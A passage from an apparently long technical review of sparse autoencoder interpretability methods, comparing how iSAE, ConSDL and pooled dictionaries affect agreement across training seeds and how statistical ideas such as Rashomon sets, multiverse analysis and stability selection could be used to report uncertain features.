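Nelson and colleagues tested these changes on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features, 40 of them active, and 512 million training tokens. All versions used the same training recipe. In this table, "iSAE" has signed activations and the penalty, and "multistep iSAE" adds the new encoder.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap | Code overlap with matching pursuit |
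|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Multistep iSAE | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

Signed activations alone gave the highest agreement for both dictionaries and codes, but slightly increased the error. Part of the gain in code overlap might come from the measurement. If the matching ignores sign, it can pair a TopK feature with the near-opposite of its true counterpart, and the two would rarely fire on the same input.

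The penalty lowered $R$ as intended, from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. But it lowered the overlap of the encoder's codes from 0.631 to 0.526. On the vision model DINOv2, the penalty raised this overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

The multistep encoder is the most direct test of the idea that better codes make runs agree. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error of the four versions but also the lowest agreement. The last column of the table also counts against the idea. For this column, Nelson and colleagues replaced the trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that adds one feature at a time and readjusts the strengths. In every row, the resulting codes overlapped less between runs than the encoder's own codes did. However, matching pursuit is also only approximate, and the dictionaries had been trained with a different encoder.

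The result on synthetic data was the opposite. With 4,096 true features at random directions, the multistep iSAE reached a dictionary agreement of 0.999 and a code overlap of 0.997. The version with a one-pass encoder had a dictionary agreement of 0.933 but a code overlap of only 0.487. Replacing that encoder with matching pursuit, while keeping the same dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.913, so the one-pass encoder caused most of the low overlap.

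But these data suited the new method. Each true feature was as likely to have a negative strength as a positive one, so an ordinary TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 features to represent them all. The TopK SAE's low dictionary agreement of 0.606 is therefore weak evidence about real models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle on real activations, and say their SAEs may also have been too small. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sums of a few features, in which case a more flexible encoder has more ways to fit the remainder.

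Higher agreement didn't make the SAEs more useful in general. Nelson and colleagues ran four tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs:

| SAE | Probing | Selective removal of a concept | Removing a spurious correlation | Language model's loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.381 | 3.974 |
| Signed TopK | 0.906 | 0.031 | 0.330 | 4.004 |
| iSAE | 0.907 | 0.043 | 0.348 | 4.003 |
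| Multistep iSAE | 0.908 | 0.044 | 0.293 | 3.906 |

Signed TopK, the version whose runs agreed most, came last on three of the four tests, though the differences in loss and probing were very small. The spurious-correlation test removes features by setting them to zero. Nelson and colleagues note that this may favour ordinary TopK SAEs, where zero clearly means a concept is absent.

### Finding each code separately

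Choi and colleagues go further and remove the encoder altogether. Their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), repeats three steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the code of each input that minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - A z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0 .$$

It does this with FISTA, a standard algorithm that starts from zero and improves the code in small steps. Each step reduces the reconstruction error, subtracts a little from every activation and sets any negative results to zero.

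The next step is *refitting*. The L1 penalty makes activations too small because it grows with their size. If an input is a single feature at strength 3 and $\lambda = 0.75$, the best activation under the penalty is only 2.25. ConSDL therefore keeps the features that FISTA selected and readjusts their strengths without the penalty, which brings the activation in this example back to 3.

Finally, ConSDL holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary. The loss for this step is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on features that are active together and point in similar directions. Each active feature is penalized only for its similarity to the closest other active feature, and only if their cosine similarity exceeds a set margin.

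Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models. They used three dictionary sizes (from 3,072 to 12,288 features) and three sparsity levels, for a total of 36 configurations with three seeds each. The percentages in this table compare ConSDL with the best of those six types on each measure.

| Model | Dictionary agreement | Against the best other type | Code agreement | Against the best other type |
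|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.78 | +4.8% | 0.73 | +16.8% |
| DINOv2 | 0.84 | +1.6% | 0.78 | +14.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.88 | +2.3% | 0.82 | +9.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.77 | +1.1% |
| Average | 0.84 | +1.9% | 0.78 | +13.3% |

Code agreement improves substantially on three of the four models. No other type did well on both measures. MP-SAE came close on dictionary agreement, with an average of 0.82, but averaged only 0.49 on code agreement. TopK had the highest code agreement among the others, at 0.69, and averaged 0.73 on dictionary agreement.

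The smaller differences are less certain because of how Choi and colleagues chose the settings. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, they tried several penalty weights and kept the one with the best combination of dictionary agreement and usable features. For the TopK types, the target sparsity determined $k$, so they had no similar choice to make. This selection could account for some of the 1.9% advantage in dictionary agreement.

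On Pythia-160M, ConSDL hardly improved agreement over a plain ReLU SAE. With 3,072 features and about 128 active, the ReLU SAE scored 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.78 for codes, and ConSDL scored 0.85 and 0.78. ConSDL also explained less of the variance, 86% compared with 90% for ReLU and 95% for TopK. A method meant to find better codes should reconstruct at least as well as a one-pass encoder at similar sparsity. The L1 penalty may be part of the reason, since it selects features by total activation rather than by how well a fixed number of them can reconstruct the input.

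ConSDL's probing results were close to those of the other methods. In the largest dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the best single ConSDL feature for a concept scored 0.73 on average over 113 tasks, level with the best SAEs. With five features, ConSDL scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the best SAE. This is only weak evidence that the dictionary is good, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random dictionaries did almost as well as trained ones on probing.

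### Which iSAE ConSDL was compared with

For iSAE, one of the six SAE types, Choi and colleagues cite Hindupur and colleagues in the main text but Nelson and colleagues in the appendix. The appendix describes signed activations and the isometry penalty with the same weight that Nelson and colleagues used, so this is their iSAE. The appendix doesn't mention the multistep encoder, and the measured compute matches that of an ordinary TopK SAE, so the comparison almost certainly used the one-pass version.

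The two papers rank the codes from iSAE and TopK in opposite orders. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found more overlap for iSAE than for TopK (0.526 against 0.398), whereas Choi and colleagues found much lower code agreement for iSAE (0.43 against 0.69). The two groups studied different layers, trained on different text and used different measures.

There is also some reason to doubt the low iSAE score. For the same CLIP configuration, Choi and colleagues report a code agreement for iSAE of 0.588 in one comparison and 0.37 in another. ConSDL's score also varies, between 0.744 and 0.66, while the scores of the other types hardly differ. Sign could be part of the explanation for iSAE. If a feature points in opposite directions in two runs, its activations will have opposite signs, and their correlation will be negative unless the signs are aligned first, as Nelson and colleagues did.

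### How duplicate features inflate agreement

Duplicate features can raise a dictionary's agreement score. Suppose an SAE has ten features, five that match across runs at a cosine of 0.95 and five at 0.40, for an average of 0.675. If each run replaces the five weaker features with copies of the five stronger ones, the average rises to 0.95, but the dictionary has only half as many distinct features. Duplicates can also lower the score, as they did in Song and colleagues' oversized SAEs.

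Choi and colleagues found the inflating effect when they removed parts of ConSDL. These are the results for dictionaries with 12,288 features and roughly 110 to 130 active per input:

| Model and version | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement | Duplicate features | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sparse coding only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 | 0 |
| CLIP, with refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 | 0 |
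| CLIP, with similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 | 0 |
| CLIP, full ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M, sparse coding only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| Pythia-160M, with refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3,191 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M, with similarity penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 239 | 8,652 |
| Pythia-160M, full ConSDL | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

On both models, the version with refitting and no similarity penalty had the highest dictionary agreement, but thousands of its features were near-copies of others. When Choi and colleagues removed features that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with another feature, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.79 on Pythia-160M. The full method, which had almost no duplicates to remove, scored 0.78 on CLIP and 0.81 on Pythia-160M.

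Agreement scores are hard to interpret without a count of duplicate features. Duplicates may also inflate the score of MP-SAE, ConSDL's closest rival on dictionary agreement. On average, only 76% of MP-SAE's features were neither duplicates nor permanently inactive, compared with nearly 100% for ConSDL. ConSDL's real advantage may therefore be larger than the difference in their scores.

The ablation also weakens the claim that accurate codes are enough for runs to agree. Sparse coding alone produced mostly duplicate features on CLIP. With sparse coding alone on Pythia-160M, about 80% of features never fired and the runs barely agreed. Agreement on Pythia-160M became high only with refitting, which also raised explained variance from 69% to 92%.

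### Which preferences remain

The arbitrariness objection is weaker against the two penalties here than against those that reward agreement or shrink the dictionary, because these two don't produce the high agreement. The isometry penalty lowered agreement on Pythia-160M, and the similarity penalty lowered ConSDL's raw scores on both models in the ablation.

Both penalties are still preferences, and they could distort what an SAE finds. For example, a model might represent "dog" and "labrador", which are often active together, in similar directions. The penalties would push those features apart in every run. There is some independent reason for such a penalty, since concepts that are active together interfere with each other and a model would benefit from keeping them distinct. But we can't infer from this how much separation to expect.

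Signed activations are more open to the objection, because they did raise agreement. Treating opposite directions as one feature makes sense if the two concepts are related, such as "hot" and "cold". But Bal's small network stored unrelated features in almost exactly opposite directions. A signed SAE could represent two such features as one, and every run might agree on this mixture.

ConSDL also keeps the L1 penalty, and a more accurate solver reproduces that penalty's biases more closely. Dorrell showed that an L1 penalty can lead a dictionary to split a general concept into specific ones. Refitting changes ConSDL's objective, so Dorrell's result does not apply exactly, but ConSDL does tend to split concepts. On CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. One feature for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary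 corresponded to six in a larger one. Across the four models, 45–55% of the consistent features in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs.

Choi and colleagues present this as the discovery of finer-grained concepts, and the details do recur across seeds. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features were consistent, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. This helps anyone who wants to reuse feature descriptions after retraining. But agreement between seeds doesn't show whether the model uses something closer to one retriever feature or six.

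A fairer test of the original diagnosis would keep the loss and the dictionary size fixed and change only the number of steps the solver takes for each code. If better codes make runs agree, agreement should rise with the number of steps, without an increase in duplicates. Nelson and colleagues came closest to this test when they replaced only the encoder, and agreement fell.

Accurate codes also take longer to compute. With 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE and about 22 times as long to compute codes afterwards, excluding the time to run the language model. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, with at most about 162 million parameters, because comparing many methods, settings and seeds takes a lot of compute. They say they have not established whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters. Their largest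 dictionaries were less than a tenth the size of those that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B.

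## Reporting several dictionaries, or only what holds across them

On real models, none of these training methods makes independent runs agree completely. A researcher can also accept the disagreement, train several SAEs, and report either what each one finds or only what holds in all of them. Statisticians faced a similar problem long before SAEs, and some of their methods apply here.

### A family of nearly equal dictionaries

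*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes training one small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions that had about the same test error but gave different pictures of the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one event. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), researchers therefore can't determine which of the equally good models generated the data.

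Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a formal definition of the set of good models, which they call a Rashomon set. For SAEs, let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every SAE of one type, size and sparsity, let $L(s)$ be the average loss of SAE $s$, and let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be a reference SAE. The family is then

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, s \in \mathcal{S} : L(s) \le L(s_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

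Ideally, the reference would be the best possible SAE. Nobody knows which one that is, so the best available run has to serve as the reference.

The features that appear in every member of the family depend heavily on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs whose dictionaries stayed near a random start explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. A tolerance of six points would admit all such SAEs, whatever their random start, so hardly any feature would appear in every member. A tolerance of one point would exclude them. A reasonable choice for $\varepsilon$ is the spread in loss between well-trained runs that differ only in their seed.

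Fisher and colleagues use the family to report a range instead of a single number. For example, they compute the lowest and highest reliance on race among all the good models that predict reoffending scores. They can do this for linear models and some extensions, but leave neural networks, which include SAEs, as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also notes that such families are hard to compute for all but simple kinds of model.

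Training with different seeds is a practical substitute, but it samples only the part of the family that one training recipe reaches. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the 96 SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. This recipe may never find other dictionaries that fit equally well, so the range across seeds can be too narrow. Some runs may also train badly and end up outside the family, so it makes sense to compare losses before comparing features.

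*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for reporting more than one explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set, or in practice a confidence set, rather than one arbitrary member.

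The paper also distinguishes estimation error, which is variation from limited data and imperfect training, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Better estimates of uncertainty do not fix non-identifiability. Differences between seeds can come from either. If the runs have different losses and their dictionaries become more similar with more training, estimation error is the likelier cause. If the losses are nearly equal and the dictionaries stay different, the data and the loss probably don't determine a single dictionary.

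### A reappearance rate for each feature

The simplest report is a single dictionary that gives, for each feature, the share of other runs in which it reappeared. A reader might see that a feature for reflexive pronouns reappeared in 19 of 20 other runs, and one for words starting with "Tor" in only 1 of 20. This keeps every feature in the dictionary and lets readers decide how much recurrence they need, but it leaves out features that most other runs learned and the published run missed.

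In the abstract of their ICML paper, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". Their control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights supports the null check well. The evidence does not establish that stability is a faithfulness filter, since runs can agree on a wrong feature and a real but rare feature may not reappear in another run.

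A rate based on two or three runs is also very uncertain. If a feature returns in each independent run with probability 0.75, it appears in both of two further runs only $0.75^2 = 56\%$ of the time. In the other direction, suppose that a feature has returned in all of $n$ further runs. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

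$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Further runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 95 | 3% |

The run in which the researcher first noticed the feature doesn't count, since the feature was certain to be there. Even a feature that Gerasimov and colleagues label "stable" could have a true failure rate of about 9%, because the label allows up to four misses in 95 runs.

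Two runs are more informative if one already knows how features' return rates are distributed in similar SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. With that distribution, between two thirds and four fifths of the features that return in both of two further runs would be stable. Returning in both runs would be weaker evidence of stability at the setting in *Neighbor Crowding* where only 3% of features were stable.

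Claims about several features require each feature to reappear at a higher rate. If a circuit consists of ten features, and each independently has a 95% chance of reappearing in another run, all ten will reappear only about 60% of the time.

### The shared subspace

Runs may learn different features and still recover the same subspace, as they do on the circle. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such common subspaces among the unstable features of their GPT-2 SAEs.

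They first measured how many dimensions these features occupy. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix of their dictionary vectors, which measure how far the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the *effective rank* is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr).$$

The effective rank equals $r$ if the vectors spread equally over $r$ directions and not at all over the others. In samples of equal size, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of a possible 768.

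Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the main directions of the unstable features in one run approximated the unstable features in another run well, even though the individual features rarely matched. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their dictionary vectors in one run worked almost as well in other runs.

This is evidence that the unstable features aren't random directions, but the subspace is large. A random 480-dimensional subspace would capture 62% of the squared length of an average vector in GPT-2's activation space. Part of the overlap may also come from the uneven variance of the activations. Every run has to fit the same variance, so different runs could favour the same broad region without recovering the same concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for one mechanism of seed dependence but haven't proved that it produces every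 unstable feature.

They demonstrated the mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run. The features learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly.

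The 20 features in the plane violate the spark condition, so the theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary doesn't apply here.

The low rate of 25% also suggests that the runs recovered the plane only approximately. If each run had learned 20 random directions within the plane, almost all of them would have had a match in another run at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. Assuming that threshold was used, many of the learned vectors must have pointed partly out of the plane. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, in which the similarity of the learned subspaces was clearly above a random baseline but not perfect.

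The individual features in the plane were not entirely lost, either. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of all the other features and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. This required knowing how many true features lay in the plane, but it means that the data contained information about individual features that the SAEs had not captured. Disagreement between SAEs therefore does not prove that the data leave the features undetermined.

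Reporting a subspace suits claims that don't depend on how researchers divide it, such as that removing a certain plane makes the model stop distinguishing weekdays. It works best when the subspace has only a few dimensions. A subspace with an effective rank of 450 has no useful description, so researchers would first need to split it into small groups of related features, perhaps with Bhalla and colleagues' method.

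### Repeating the analysis

The most thorough option is to repeat the whole analysis in every dictionary and compare the conclusions. Psychologists call this *multiverse analysis*. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied it to a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. The original researchers had made several debatable choices, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile and whether to count women who are dating as single. For the first of the two original studies, Steegen and colleagues built 120 data sets from reasonable combinations of such choices, and the effect was statistically significant in only seven of them.

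In the second study, the effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 data sets. Much of the variation depended on how the researchers classified women who were dating, so a clearer question about relationships would have removed it. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating" the multiverse. It requires a better measurement or a better theory, and fixing one option in advance doesn't achieve it. An SAE researcher who makes all runs agree through an arbitrary penalty is likewise only fixing an option.

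*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes a related method for finding the few variables that matter among thousands. The method repeatedly applies a selection procedure to random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in a large share of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested it on data about 4,088 genes of a bacterium and its rate of vitamin production, scrambling the values of all but six genes so that only those six could have a real connection to the rate. An ordinary selection procedure, tuned for prediction, selected 14 scrambled genes. With repeated selection, at least four of the six unscrambled genes stood out clearly, and in a version with extra randomness all six ranked above every scrambled one.

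The method also limits the number of false selections. If the procedure selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average, and $\pi$ is the share of halves in which a variable must appear, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 4,088 genes, an average of 20 selected, and a cut-off of 0.9, the bound is about 0.12. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that cut-offs are usually between 0.6 and 0.9, with about 100 repetitions.

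SAE researchers can't use this bound as it stands, because it assumes a fixed list of variables and each SAE run learns its own features. The bound also assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) drops that second assumption, but its bounds concern variables that the procedure rarely selects, whether or not they are truly irrelevant, so they guarantee only stability. Researchers can still use random halves by training each SAE on a different half of the text, as well as with a different seed. This would also test whether a finding depends on particular documents.

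### A procedure for one claim

Suppose that a researcher has found a feature in one SAE that seems to drive a model's refusals of harmful requests. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give general guidance on multiverse analysis, and an adaptation to this claim could look like this:

1. State the claim in a form that applies to any dictionary. "Feature 4,112 drives refusals" concerns only one run. "There is a feature that fires on harmful requests, and removing it lowers the refusal rate on these 500 prompts by at least 20 percentage points" can be true or false in every run.
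2. Choose the family, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the number of runs before seeing any results, and register the plan.
3. Find the candidate in each dictionary by the same rule, such as the feature that best separates harmful from harmless requests on a different set of prompts. If a dictionary has no candidate, count it as a failure.
4. Remove the candidate and measure the refusal rate. For comparison, do the same with random features that fire equally often.
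5. Report every result, the number of failures, and any choices that the failures have in common.

To choose the family, a researcher can use Short and colleagues' distinction between options that are individually defensible and options that are interchangeable for the question at hand. Two seeds are interchangeable. An SAE with 1,000 features and one with 100,000 are both defensible, but they divide the activations at different levels of detail, so their results should be tallied separately. It may be unclear whether TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are interchangeable. Short and colleagues leave such cases to the researcher, depending on whether the analysis is exploratory.

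The rule in the third step doesn't look for the feature with the highest cosine to the original, because that would test whether a direction recurs, and the claim is about what a feature does. Two features can fire on exactly the same inputs and still have a cosine below 0.7, as with "dog" and "labrador".

Suppose the researcher trains 20 further SAEs. In 17 of them, removing the candidate lowers the refusal rate by 22 to 41 points, and in the other three by less than five points. The observed failure rate is 15%, with a 95% upper bound of 34%. The three failures may occur because, for example, two features both promote refusal, and removing one leaves the other in place. If removing both has the expected effect, the claim should be about a small group of features. The researcher would then need new runs to test the revised claim, because these 20 suggested it.

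One could test the claim harder by searching for a counterexample. This would mean training an SAE with an extra loss term that penalizes any single feature for separating harmful from harmless requests, and accepting the result only if its ordinary loss stays within $\varepsilon$. If no single feature in an accepted SAE separates the requests, the claim depends on the choice of dictionary, even if every ordinary seed supports it. This comes closer to Fisher and colleagues' range, which covers the whole family. But a failed search would be only weak evidence for the claim, since it may have missed a counterexample.

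### Pooling the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary is a compromise between one run and many. They went through the features of all the runs in order, adding each to the pool only if its cosine with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappears, used the 16,384 most frequent ones as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

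The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the *least* frequent features gave worse results than starting from random weights. On four tests from SAEBench, the pooled dictionary did about as well as an ordinary SAE:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
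| Selective removal of a concept | 0.107 | 0.090 |

A pooled dictionary is still a single dictionary, and it depends on several arbitrary choices. One is the order in which features enter the pool. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.77, so each counts as a copy of the next. If the feature at 0° enters first, the pool keeps those at 0° and 80°. If the feature at 40° enters first, the pool keeps only that one. The threshold, the size of the new dictionary and the set of runs are also choices. The brief training at the end also changes the result, because it moved some features to directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

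The pooled dictionary is still less arbitrary than one from a single run, because its features were selected for recurring across runs that weren't trained to agree. It would make a good shared reference if its publishers included the reappearance rates. It isn't canonical in Leask and colleagues' sense, since the procedure doesn't ensure that the dictionary is complete or that its features are indivisible. One could test how close it is to unique by building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of 48 runs and comparing them.

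### What it costs

Training and matching several dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a billion tokens, so the 96 runs in their main experiment used 96 billion. Researchers can save some of this compute by computing the language model's activations once and reusing them for every run. EleutherAI needed eight hours to match one pair of dictionaries with 131,000 features. At that rate, matching all 190 pairs among 20 dictionaries would take 63 days, and matching 19 of them to a single reference would take about six days. The nearest-neighbour rule is much faster.

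*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that good statistical practice need not require much computation. It recommends comparing a finding with the same analysis on randomized networks, and 20 of these are enough for a $p$-value below 0.05. Many such checks reuse existing activations, but testing whether an SAE finds similar features in a network with random weights requires training a new SAE for each random network. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This seems right for SAEs too, since someone browsing a dictionary for ideas needs only one run.

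Results from many dictionaries are also harder to communicate. Researchers can discuss a numbered feature in a public SAE, look at its examples and build on each other's labels. They can't do this with "a feature of this kind in 17 of 20 runs", because that description doesn't identify one specific feature. Researchers could keep most of this convenience by publishing one reference dictionary, reporting how often each of its features recurs across runs, and storing the other runs for anyone who wants to check a claim.

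Reporting only what holds across all dictionaries would discard many rare features, and whether that is acceptable depends on the claim. To show that a model has a feature for deception, one dictionary may be enough if interventions on the feature confirm its role. To argue that there is no such feature, an auditor has to look at everything that *any* run found, so the union of the dictionaries is more useful for an audit than their overlap. If a feature appears in one run in 20, an auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

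Adding runs doesn't correct a bias that all the runs share. Fisher and colleagues' range contains the right answer only if at least one good model relies on the variable as much as the true process does. Similarly, if an L1 penalty removes the general "dog" feature from every SAE, training with more seeds won't recover it. Including several types of SAE in the analysis helps, but all of them still describe activations as sparse sums. Analyzing the model's own neurons avoids dictionary seeds entirely, but several incompatible explanations can still pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks.
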